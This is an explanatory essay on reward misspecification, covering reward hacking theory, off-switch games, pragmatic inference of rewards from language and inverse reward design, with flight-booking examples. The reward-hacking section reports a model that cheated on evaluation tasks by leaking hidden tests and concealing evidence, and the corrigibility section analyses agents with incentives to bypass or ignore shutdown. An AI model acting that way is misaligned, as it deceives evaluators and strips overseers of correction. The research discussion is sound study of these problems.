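The search still helps, since a randomly chosen option is worth 0 on average. But the top-scoring option is worth only half its score, and the best option by true value would have been worth about 3.2. The overestimate also grows with the number of options, from about 1.1 with 10 to about 3.4 with a million. Larger errors do more damage. If their standard deviation is 3 instead of 1, the top-scoring option among 1,000 scores about 10 and is worth about 1.

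If the size of its errors is known, a system can correct for this by halving every score. In this example the ranking stays the same, but the correction could still affect whether the system acts at all or asks first. If some options have noisier scores than others, the correction can also change the ranking.

The problem is much worse when the errors are heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. If a fare database occasionally drops digits, so that a $900 ticket appears at $9, a search for the lowest fare will find these errors first. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if value and error are independent, and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, the average value of the selected options falls back to the average of all options as the score required for selection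 rises. If the 1,000 errors followed a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, for example, the top score would typically be in the hundreds, and the option behind it would be worth roughly 0 on average. With sufficiently light-tailed errors and no upper limit on value, the average value of the selected options instead grows without bound as the required score rises.

Developers who train language models on a learned reward usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, partly to limit such damage. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty gives no guarantee against heavy-tailed errors, because some policies can reach an arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the original model and being no more useful. They also tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but the theorem for light-tailed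 errors assumes that errors are independent of value, which they think is false in practice.

### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues gave reward hacking its first formal definition. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π under a reward function R, and J′(π) for its expected return under another reward function R′. The pair is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π₁ and π₂ such that

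J(π₁) < J(π₂) and J′(π₁) > J′(π₂)

A proxy reward and an intended reward are an unhackable pair if no change of policy that raises the expected proxy return can lower the expected intended return. R1 and R3 are hackable because switching from C to A raises the R1 score from −115 to −90 but lowers the R3 score from −115 to −290.

Their main result is that almost no imperfect proxy passes this test. If an agent may choose its actions at random with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This also holds when the policies are limited to nearly optimal ones, or to nearly deterministic ones.

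The flight table shows why random policies matter. If the intended reward is R2 and the proxy is minus the travel time, both rank the flights B, C, A. But they rank some random policies differently. A policy that books B three times out of four and A otherwise averages 5 hours, which beats the 6 hours of flight C. Under R2 it averages −177.5, which is worse than C's −175. The ranking of mixed policies depends on how large the gaps between flights are, so two reward functions rank all the mixtures in the same way only if the relative sizes of their gaps match.

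With a finite set of policies, imperfect but unhackable proxies always exist. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Roughly, a proxy can safely leave things out if together they matter less than any single thing it includes.

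Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability does not guarantee hacking. On the flight table, an agent that fully optimises travel time books B, which is also the best flight under R2. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider the definition too restrictive and offer one that depends on a base policy, such as people's ordinary behaviour. In their definition, a proxy must correlate with the intended reward on the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy then gives a lower intended reward than the base policy did.

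Suppose the traveller's assistant has always booked B or C with equal probability. R1 gives each of these flights the same score as R3 does, so R1 is a perfectly correlated proxy for R3. Optimising R1 leads to A, which scores −290 under R3, while the assistant's usual bookings average −127.5. This definition seems closer to what people usually mean by reward hacking. It also suggests a remedy, which is to penalise the agent for reaching situations that the base policy rarely reaches. This improved the intended reward in the environments Laidlaw and colleagues tested, which included traffic control and blood glucose regulation. The drawback is that the agent stays close to what people already do.

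### A system that is certain has no reason to accept correction

People can catch some of these errors if the agent lets them intervene. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues ask when an agent has an incentive to allow this. In their model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot tries to maximise the human's reward, which it may not know exactly.

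Suppose the agent plans to book flight A, and a backup system will book C if the traveller stops the agent. Compared with C, A is worth +25 under R1 and −175 under R3. The agent assigns a probability of 95% to R1 and 5% to R3.

- Booking at once is worth 0.95 × 25 − 0.05 × 175 = 15.
- Waiting for a traveller who always decides correctly is worth 0.95 × 25 + 0.05 × 0 = 23.75.

The agent does better by waiting, even though it is confident that A is right, because the traveller would stop it exactly when A is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the agent assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

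An agent that is certain of R1 is indifferent between booking at once and waiting, because both are worth 25. If the traveller decides wrongly one time in ten, waiting is worth only 22.5 to this agent, so it gains by bypassing the traveller. For the agent with 5% doubt, waiting is then worth 20.5, still more than the 15 from booking at once. Bypassing a human can be right, however. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch. Too much uncertainty is also a problem, because an agent that is very unsure what people want achieves little for them.

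This argument assumes that the agent is already trying to maximise the human's reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes getting an agent to do this as a difficult open problem. The argument also assumes that the human's decision is the agent's only source of information, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

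The most serious limit of a candidate set is that it may not contain the right reward. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and a safe action is worth 1. Only the human knows whether θ is 0 or 1. If a programming error changes the minus to a plus, the risky action looks better for either value of θ. The agent is still uncertain about θ, but nothing the human does can change its choice, so it ignores an instruction to shut down. Similarly, if none of a booking agent's candidate rewards penalises lateness, the agent will interpret the traveller's refusal of A as a mistake. In Carey's example, hard-coding the agent to obey the shutdown instruction solves the problem, unless the agent can avoid situations in which the human could give that instruction.

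The agent may also know things that the human does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with code for deleting files. Only the user knows which operating system version is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. Running the wrong code on the old version crashes the computer, for a payoff of −5, while running the wrong code on the new version gives −1. If the assistant always asks, the best average payoff is 1. This rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the less dangerous code, which suits the old version, without asking and asks only about the other. So even an agent that fully shares the aims of a perfectly rational user can have a reason to bypass that user. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information can make the agent defer less.

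*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate rewards in a strict order of priority, instead of a single reward for both the task and obedience. The agent considers the task only after the safety rewards have ruled some actions out.

### Reward hacking in current models

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating on METR's software tasks than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

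The cheating made it hard to measure what the model can do. METR estimates a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half of the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. OpenAI also acknowledges some cheating in its system card, as Buntz reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (2026).

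These observations come from tests of a finished model, so they do not show which training reward, if any, produced the behaviour. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Still, passing the hidden tests is a proxy for solving the task, and the model raised its score on that proxy without solving the task.

Inferring the reward remains a problem even if capable language models already know what people mean, because that knowledge does not affect training unless the training reward uses it. Asked about "the cheapest flight to the meeting", such a model would probably mention that the flight should arrive in time. But if developers train it on `return -price`, every update still makes flight A more likely. METR's report notes that the model concealed misbehaviour, and that OpenAI's incidents included attempts to instruct another instance to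 hide evidence. This suggests, but does not prove, that the model misbehaved despite having some information about what its developers did not want.

The objection does show that language models could be a good source of candidate rewards. But general knowledge about English, air travel or people cannot determine how much money an hour is worth to a particular traveller, and the best flight can depend on that.

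### When a single reward is enough

A well-chosen single reward is often good enough. If every plausible reading selects the same flight, it doesn't matter which one the system optimises, although somebody has to compare the readings to know this. If people have already checked the system's behaviour in similar situations, features that went together there will probably still do so. And if the traveller can cancel for free within a day, correcting a wrong booking takes a few minutes. In these cases, keeping a candidate set would add computation and perhaps annoying questions for little benefit.

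The regret also depends on which mistake the system makes. Optimising R3 when the traveller's reward was R2 leads to a regret of only 5, compared with 175 for optimising R1 when the traveller's reward was R3. A designer who must choose one reward for this table should therefore prefer R3 to R1, unless R1 is far more probable.

Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually avoided reward hacking by taking some care. They recommend training a policy on a learned reward in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. This works best when testers can see failures in advance and someone can undo the ones they miss. It offers less protection when an agent makes irreversible decisions in situations its testers never tried.

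## Inferring a probability distribution over rewards from what was said

To keep R1, R2 and R3 as candidates, a system has to work out how probable each one is given the traveller's words. The system applies Bayes' rule to the prior, here the share of travellers who hold each reward, and the probability that a traveller with each reward would use those words. A speaker model provides the second probability. Pragmatic inference means working out what people want by asking why they chose these words and not others, and a speaker model lets the system do this by calculation.

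### Listeners who reason about speakers

A common way to do the calculation is the Rational Speech Act framework, which *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) describes as a structure with three parts:

- A literal listener considers only what the words conventionally mean and rules out whatever would make the sentence false.
- A speaker with reward R chooses an utterance u with that listener in mind: P(u | R) ∝ exp(β·U(u, R)), where ∝ means "is proportional to". U is usually the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener gives to R after hearing u.
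- A pragmatic listener inverts the speaker: P(R | u) ∝ P(u | R)·P(R).

The speaker makes a noisily rational choice among utterances, and the pragmatic listener interprets the chosen utterance using Bayes' rule. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who says she ate some of the cookies. Her sentence is literally true even if she ate them all, but "all" would then have been more precise, so a listener concludes that some are left.

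The same reasoning works for flights. Suppose travellers choose between three requests: "cheapest", "cheap but quick", and "the cheapest that gets me there on time". "Cheapest" loosely fits all three rewards, while "cheap but quick" fits only R2 and the longest request fits only R3. A literal listener with no prior therefore assigns each reward a probability of 1/3 after hearing "cheapest", and assigns the matching reward a probability of 1 after hearing either of the other requests.

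With β = 1, speakers choose each request in proportion to the probability it gives their own reward. A traveller with R1 can only say "cheapest". A traveller with R2 says "cheapest" with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 1) = 0.25, and so does a traveller with R3. If 35% of travellers hold R1, 40% hold R2 and 25% hold R3, the pragmatic listener's posterior after hearing "cheapest" is 0.68 for R1, 0.20 for R2 and 0.12 for R3. Because "cheapest" literally fits all three rewards, this shift comes entirely from what the traveller could have said but didn't. The listener learns more with β = 2, since travellers with R2 or R3 then say "cheapest" only 10% of the time, and the probability of R1 rises to 0.84.

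Real travellers are less regular than this. Some with R1 would ask for "the lowest fare" instead. Those with R3 lose a lot if the agent misunderstands them, so they may mention punctuality a little more often than those with R2 mention speed. Suppose the probabilities of saying "cheapest" are 0.80, 0.20 and 0.16:

| Reward | Prior | Probability of saying "cheapest" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
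| R1 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.28 | **0.7** |
| R2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | **0.2** |
| R3 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.04 | **0.1** |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.40, gives the posterior. The request changes the most probable reward from R2 to R1. The probabilities in the third column don't have to add up to one, since each describes a different kind of traveller. Only their ratios affect the posterior, so it would be the same if every traveller were half as likely to say "cheapest".

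### Pointing at a flight and describing a preference

People who ask for a flight can be trying both to get the right flight now and to tell the agent what they like in general. Lin and colleagues built a speaker model with a term for each purpose. Suppose a traveller wants an expensive JetBlue flight. The choice alone suggests that the traveller likes JetBlue and high prices. But if the traveller calls it "the JetBlue flight" rather than "the expensive flight", the carrier probably mattered more, and the traveller may still prefer cheap flights, other things being equal.

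Write w for the weights in the traveller's reward, M for the set of flights on offer and f for one of those flights. The derivation has three steps:

1. A traveller with weights w has flight f in mind with probability P(f | w, M), which is proportional to exp(β·w·φ(f)).
2. The traveller then chooses words either to point at f or to describe w: P(u | f, w, M) = α·P(u | f, M) + (1 − α)·P(u | w).
3. The listener doesn't know f, so it sums over the flights, weighting each by its probability from step 1. The description part does not depend on f, and the probabilities of the flights add up to one, so that part stays as it is.

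The result is

P(u | w, M) = α·P_action(u | w, M) + (1 − α)·P_reward(u | w)

where P_action(u | w, M) = Σ P(u | f, M)·P(f | w, M), summed over the flights. The action term is high for words that would lead a listener to book the flight that is best under w. The reward term is high for words that describe w well, whatever is on offer. Lin and colleagues call α the speaker's "nearsightedness". A speaker with α = 1 cares only about the present booking. Earlier systems that first map words to actions and then infer a reward from the actions, including the one built by Fu and colleagues, implicitly assume α = 1.

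In the implementation, one neural network predicts which flight a phrase refers to. A phrase is treated as a likely way to refer to a flight if it would lead this network to pick that flight. A separate network scores how well phrases describe a list of weights. Lin and colleagues set β to infinity, so the speaker always has the best flight in mind. They use short phrases from the training data to approximate the set of things a person could have said.

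The table below applies the formula to the traveller's request, with reward terms of 0.80, 0.20 and 0.16. If the traveller can see flights A, B and C, only someone with R1 would use "cheapest" to refer to the flight they want, so the table uses action terms of 0.80, 0 and 0. If the screen instead shows one flight that is the cheapest, the fastest and on time, all three kinds of traveller want it, and the action term is 0.80 for each.

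| Assumption about the speaker | Likelihood of "cheapest" under R1, R2, R3 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Describes preferences without seeing any flights | 0.80, 0.20, 0.16 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Sees A, B and C, with α = 0.5 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.08 | 0.82, 0.12, 0.06 |
| Sees A, B and C, with α = 1 | 0.80, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Sees one flight that is best in every way, with α = 0.5 | 0.80, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.20 |
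| Says "cheapest" out of habit, whatever they want | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.35, 0.40, 0.25 |

The probability of R1 given the same word ranges from 0.35 to 1. A traveller who asks an agent to search for flights has usually not seen any, so the first row fits the request best.

### Results on FlightPref

Lin and colleagues tested the model on FlightPref, the dataset from their two-player booking game. It contains 2,568 utterances from 813 games. In each new round, the player acting as assistant could book a flight or ask for another description. A correct booking earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking lost 20, so players had a reason to say things that would still be useful in later rounds.

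The main measure is held-out accuracy. After each utterance, the model estimates the user's weights. Lin and colleagues use the estimate to choose a flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three, and check how often it is the user's best option. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Action term only (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Reward term only (α = 0) | 57.8% |
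| Both terms (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Oracle that picks the better single-term model each round | 62.9% |

The full model does about as well as one given the exact values of three randomly chosen weights and no information about the other five, which scores 60.2%. Adding the action term to the reward term gains only 1.3 points, though the difference is statistically significant. The speaker model seems to matter more, since two versions that predict the weights directly from the words, without calculating how likely a speaker would be to use those words, score 53.6% and 52.7%.

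How much each term contributes depends on the utterance. After "the cheaper the better", the action-only model was 37 percentage points more accurate than the reward-only model, because the flight the user pointed at revealed more than the words did. The reward-only model did better on long complaints about particular airlines. The oracle gains its extra 3.8 points because it is given the type of each utterance, which Lin and colleagues note is hard to determine. For example, "I like the cheap JetBlue flight" could express a general liking for JetBlue, or the carrier's name could just identify the flight.

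As a game goes on, people tend to repeat the same strong preferences, so their words add less information each round, while each flight they point at gives new evidence about all eight features.

The evaluation set consists of the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players understood each other best, so accuracy on ordinary conversations might be lower. The game also assigned rewards at random, which made a uniform prior correct. Real travellers mostly prefer cheaper flights, so a prior that reflects this could help a real system.

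Held-out accuracy tests only part of what the model infers, because the evaluation uses only the mean of the model's distribution over weight lists. For the flight request, the mean weights on price, hours and lateness are −1, 0.2 × −10 = −2, and 0.1 × −200 = −20. A system that assigned probability 1 to these weights, which value an hour at $2 and punctuality at $20, would have the same mean, even though no candidate has them. The mean is enough for picking the flight with the highest expected reward, because the reward is linear in the weights. But it doesn't show how much the candidates differ, and so whether asking a question would be worthwhile. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right, for instance whether readings given a probability of 0.1 are correct about one time in ten.

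### Instructions, descriptions and the speaker's horizon

Lin and colleagues fixed α at 0.5 for every speaker. Sumers and colleagues relate the choice of words to how long the listener will be acting on them. In their model, a guide who knows the value of mushrooms says one thing to a tourist, who then picks one mushroom from each of H patches. The guide can see only the first patch. A longer horizon H means the tourist will act more independently.

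Mushrooms come in three colours and three textures, each with a value from −2 to 2, and the value of a mushroom is the sum of its two features. The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "blue is −2". A literal listener follows an instruction if that mushroom is present and otherwise picks at random. After a description, it fixes the value of that one feature and stays uncertain about the rest. The guide values an utterance at

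U = (1/H)·U_present + (1 − 1/H)·U_future

where U_present is the listener's expected reward in the visible patch and U_future is its average expected reward over all possible patches.

Sumers and colleagues simulated guides for all 84 possible patches of three mushrooms, with horizons from 1 to 10. Instructions worked best at a horizon of 1, since they can always single out the best mushroom in view. Descriptions did better at longer horizons because they still help when that mushroom is absent. In one example, a guide with a short horizon singles out the spotted red mushroom, one with an intermediate horizon warns about blue mushrooms, and one with a long horizon describes green mushrooms, although the visible patch contains no green ones. When booking flights, "book flight B" is an instruction, while "an hour is worth about $10 to me" is a description.

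A pragmatic listener who inverts this speaker model needs to know the horizon H. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated what happens when the listener gets H wrong. The guide considered only the visible patch (H = 1), while the listener assumed horizons of up to 10. When the listener assumed too long a horizon, it did worse in future patches than a literal listener, because it treated a remark about three mushrooms as the most useful thing the guide could have said about all mushrooms and so inferred far too much about the features involved. Guides with a short horizon also exaggerate, for example by calling a feature +2 when it is +1, because that makes the listener more likely to pick the right mushroom now.

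The remedy is to infer the horizon together with the reward:

P(w | u, M) ∝ Σ P(u | w, M, H)·P(H)·P(w)

Here M is the visible patch and the sum runs over possible horizons. An instruction makes a short horizon more probable and a description makes a long one more probable, so the type of utterance affects how far the listener generalises from it. The listener draws more cautious conclusions by averaging over readings in which the words apply only to the present case. In the flight table, for example, when the traveller sees one flight that is best in every way, a system that is sure the traveller is describing a general preference gives R1 a probability of 0.70. The probability falls to 0.47 in the row with α = 0.5, where the system thinks it equally likely that the traveller is only pointing at that flight.

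For the experiment in *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people to act as guides and kept the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists, choosing an instruction or a description for each from drop-down menus, which gave 2,772 utterances. The tourists would visit one, two or four patches in total (H = 1, 2 or 4). Guides mostly gave instructions when H was 1 and descriptions when it was larger, as the model predicts.

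The next table shows how well different listeners did with these utterances. Regret here is the total reward an agent loses over 25 choices when it starts from the guide's advice and also learns from experience. Without advice, regret was 12.14.

| Listener | Average reward in future patches | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
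| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Listeners that inferred the horizon did slightly better in future patches than listeners that knew it, probably because people don't follow the speaker model exactly even when the experimenter sets the horizon. Assuming too long a horizon was risky in simulation, but that risk hardly appears in these averages, where a listener that always assumed H = 4 still did much better than a literal one.

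The benefit came entirely from instructions, for which the listener that inferred the horizon gained 0.42 over the literal listener. The literal listener is a weak baseline here because it picks at random whenever the named mushroom is missing. For descriptions, pragmatic inference made results slightly worse, by 0.07. In the speaker model, guides exaggerate when that helps, so the listener discounted the stated values, but people almost always gave true ones. A booking agent with the same speaker model might also discount a traveller's plain statement of what an hour is worth.

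### When the speaker model is wrong

An error in the speaker model can make the system confident in the wrong reward, and more data can make this worse. Suppose a traveller with R3 says "cheapest" out of habit on every trip, and the system uses the likelihoods 0.80, 0.20 and 0.16 each time. It treats the requests as independent given the reward, as Lin and colleagues' base models do with utterances. After one request, R3 has a probability of 0.1. After three, R3 has a probability of about 0.006 and R1 about 0.98, although the requests contained no information about what this traveller wants.

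The system can guard against this by treating the speaker's habits as another unknown. If it starts with a 50% probability that the traveller says "cheapest" 80% of the time regardless of reward, R3 still has a probability of about 0.19 after three requests. This works for the same reason as inferring the horizon. But it only helps if the system's designers have thought of that habit.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is worse when a robot learns a reward from a person. A pedagogic human chooses actions that teach the robot, while a literal human simply pursues the reward. A robot can interpret what it sees on either assumption. They prove that, in any game where the human and the robot share the same payoff, a pedagogic robot with a literal human never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic human. The proof takes two steps:

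- The literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal human, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot cannot help.
- The pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does, because the model assumes that attempts to teach are not harmful.

Reading too much into someone's behaviour is therefore the riskier error. The theorem is general enough to cover words, but Milli and Dragan tested it on demonstrations, using data from 60 people who moved around a grid with tiles of three colours, each colour either safe or dangerous. In half of the design, people were asked only to score points, and in the other half they were told that a learner would see their route. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal robot did at least as well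 as the pedagogic one even with people who were trying to teach, although the pedagogic model predicted their behaviour better.

Differences between people explain part of this. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of the people in the teaching group better. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still ahead, so real people must also depart from the model in other ways.

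A more accurate speaker model does not necessarily give better inferences. Milli and Dragan give a small numerical example, restated here with travellers. Nine people book flights, three with R1 and six with R3. Of those with R1, two say "lowest fare" and one says "cheapest". Of those with R3, two say "cheapest" and four say "don't be late". A model that matches these frequencies exactly gives "cheapest" a probability of 1/3 under both rewards, so with equal priors, R1 and R3 are equally likely after someone says "cheapest". A less accurate model, which wrongly gives "cheapest" a probability of 2/3 under R3, makes R3 twice as likely as R1, which is correct because two of the three people who said "cheapest" have R3.

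The worse speaker model gives the right answer here because its error cancels an error in the prior, which should have been 1/3 and 2/3. With the right prior, the accurate speaker model also gives the right answer. The example therefore supports testing the prior and the speaker model together, by checking the rewards they infer, more than it supports choosing inaccurate speaker models.

### Tests with recent language models

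Language models train on far more requests than FlightPref contains, so they might infer rewards from words well, but the closest recent experiments test how well they infer rewards from choices. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) adapts Lin and colleagues' flight task. In each of five rounds, a language model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which one the user wanted. The user never describes a preference. There are 624 possible users, few enough for a program called the Bayesian Assistant to calculate the exact posterior after every round.

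After five rounds, the Bayesian Assistant picked the right flight from new sets 81% of the time. The best of eight language models, Llama 3 70B, scored 58%, and human participants scored 47%. Most of the models barely improved after the first round. These models, which also include Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, are well behind current ones, so the scores do not show how well a current model would do.

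Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that, without specific training, models often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. A booking agent that assumes this gives R1 a probability close to 1 before it processes the traveller's request, and the word "cheapest" in the request then raises that probability further.

Training can reduce the problem. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models to imitate the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its early mistakes, and the models' accuracy after five rounds rose from 37–38% to 68–76%. Training on the users' true choices instead raised accuracy to only 53–62%, so the models learned more from sensible guesses under uncertainty than from the right answers. Imitating the Bayesian Assistant also improved their results on hotel recommendations and web shopping.

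Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, examined one of these models, Gemma 2 9B, more closely. The version trained on the Bayesian Assistant agreed with the assistant's choice 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. When the Bayesian-trained version disagreed, it tended to favour the assistant's second choice over its third. Simple linear classifiers could recover approximate probabilities of the user's preferences from the model's middle layers. But both trained versions put more probability on their chosen flight than the assistant did. Anyone who treated those probabilities as the model's confidence would therefore overestimate how conclusive the evidence was.

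The evidence about language is less specific. *PragReST* (2026) cites several studies from 2023 to 2025 in which language models did poorly at pragmatic inference. It proposes training models to reason counterfactually about what speakers mean, using problems the models generate themselves. A direct test of reward inference would use requests like the traveller's, vary what the speakers could see when they made them, and compare the model's probabilities with the speakers' preferences.

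## Treating a written reward as evidence about the intended one

A developer who writes `return -price` has chosen that line over other rewards, much as a traveller chooses one request over another. A system can therefore treat the line as evidence about what the developer wants, instead of maximising it literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for doing this and compares it to pragmatic inference, with the reward's designer as the speaker.

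"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and discourages driving on grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't mention. Adding a large lava penalty would not have changed the robot's behaviour on any of her test maps, so the absence of that penalty is not evidence about whether she wants the robot to avoid lava.

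The method rests on the assumption that a designer is likely to write a given proxy reward to the extent that it leads to behaviour with high intended reward in the environment the designer had in mind. Designers only have to get the behaviour right in that one environment, which is easier than writing a reward that is right everywhere. In his dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) also explains why people should bother to write rewards that the system won't take literally. A reward lets people indicate good behaviour that they couldn't demonstrate themselves. Nobody could operate the individual motors of a robot arm with seven joints, for example, but a person can write a reward and leave the system to find the movements.

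### The observation model and the posterior

Write w′ for the weights in the written reward, w for a candidate for the intended weights, and M for the environment the designer had in mind. If an agent trains on w′ in M, its trajectories have some average feature totals, such as 12 dirt cells and one grass cell. Call these totals μ(w′). The intended reward of that behaviour is then w·μ(w′), and the designer makes a noisily rational choice among the rewards they could have written:

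P(w′ | w, M) = exp(β·w·μ(w′)) / Z(w)

Z(w) = Σ exp(β·w·μ(v)), summed over every reward v the designer could have written

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(w | w′, M) ∝ P(w)·exp(β·w·μ(w′)) / Z(w)

The written weights enter the formula only through the behaviour they produce in M. Suppose the booking agent's developer writes R1 but could have written R2 or R3, and that the agent always books the flight its reward ranks highest. Let β be 0.1 and the priors 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25, as before.

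If the developer tested her code on flights A, B and C, writing R1 led to booking A. A developer who intends R1 would write R1 with probability 0.92, one who intends R2 with probability 0.03, and one who intends R3 almost never. The posterior is 0.96 for R1, 0.04 for R2 and about 0 for R3. Suppose instead that she tested it on a route with only two flights, both on time. One costs $100 and takes five hours, and the other costs $130 and takes three. All three rewards lead to booking the $100 flight, so a developer with any of the three intentions would write R1 with probability 1/3. The posterior then equals the prior, so the system learns nothing from the code about which reward she intends.

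This result depends on dividing by Z(w). On the two-flight route, the $100 flight scores −100 under R1 and −150 under R2, so the numerator alone would make R1 about 148 times as likely as R2. Dividing by Z(w) removes this gap, which arises only because R2 gives lower scores to everything on the route.

### Why the constant is hard to compute

With three possible rewards, Z(w) has three terms. With continuous weights, it is an integral over infinitely many rewards, and for each one the system must solve a planning problem to find how an agent with that reward would behave. Z(w) also differs between candidates, so it doesn't cancel when the system compares them. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested two approximations.

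One replaces the full set of rewards with a random sample of them, plus the candidate itself:

Z(w) ≈ exp(β·w·μ(w)) + Σ exp(β·w·μ(wᵢ)), summed over the sampled rewards wᵢ

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that including the candidate w in the sum helped. They suggest this is because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and no behaviour scores higher under w than that of an agent that optimises w. The system needs to compute each μ(wᵢ) only once and can reuse it for every candidate, so each new candidate requires solving one more planning problem.

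The other approximation sums over trajectories instead of rewards:

Z(w) ≈ (Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)))ᵝ, summed over all trajectories ξ in M

With this constant, the likelihood becomes

(exp(w·μ(w′)) / Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)))ᵝ

The fraction inside the brackets is the formula for a noisily rational demonstrator who shows the robot a trajectory with feature totals μ(w′). Raising it to the power β has the same effect as seeing β such demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave in M if it optimised the written reward, treats this behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on those demonstrations. A higher β means more trust in the designer.

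The approximation can be noticeably off. If flight rewards are measured in units of $10 and the developer tests on A, B and C, a traveller with R2 would choose A about 3% of the time. With β = 2, the approximate likelihood of a reward that books A is therefore 0.03², or about 0.0009. The exact formula gives 0.0018, twice as much. Both values are strong evidence against R2, but the approximation makes that evidence look stronger than it is.

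### A shortcut across lava

Suppose Alice's training maps contain no lava, and the candidate lava weights −5, 0 and +5 start out equally likely. Every reward she could have written produces routes that cross no lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w). The three candidates therefore stay equally likely, however good a designer Alice is. If the prior had favoured −5, the posterior would favour it by the same amount.

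The robot now reaches a map where a shortcut saves 4 points and crosses two lava cells.

| Lava weight | Value of the shortcut compared with going round |
|---|---|
| −5 | 4 − 10 = **−6** |
| 0 | 4 + 0 = **4** |
| +5 | 4 + 10 = **14** |

The average is 4, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. A robot that took Alice's reward literally, with a lava weight of 0, would do the same, so inferring a distribution has not changed the robot's choice. A robot that judges each route by its worst case scores the shortcut at −6 and goes round.

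Both rules depend on which candidates are in the set. Without the +5 candidate, the average falls to −1 and the robot takes the long way round under either rule. The worst-case rule rejects the shortcut whenever any candidate has a lava weight below −2, however improbable that candidate is. It also needs a sensible reference point, which here is the long way round.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a family of grid maps they call Lavaland. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The intended reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The experiments measure the share of runs in which the robot enters a lava cell.

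In two versions, the robot can identify the terrain directly. One has a feature for each terrain type, including lava, as in the shortcut example. The other has two sensors that agree on every training map, but on the test maps one registers lava as grass and the other registers it as the target. A robot that follows its written reward literally may head for the lava if the reward relies on the sensor that registers lava as the target and the lava is closer than the real target. Inverse reward design treats a reward that relies on the other sensor as equally likely, so worst-case planning sends the robot to a cell that both sensors register as the target.

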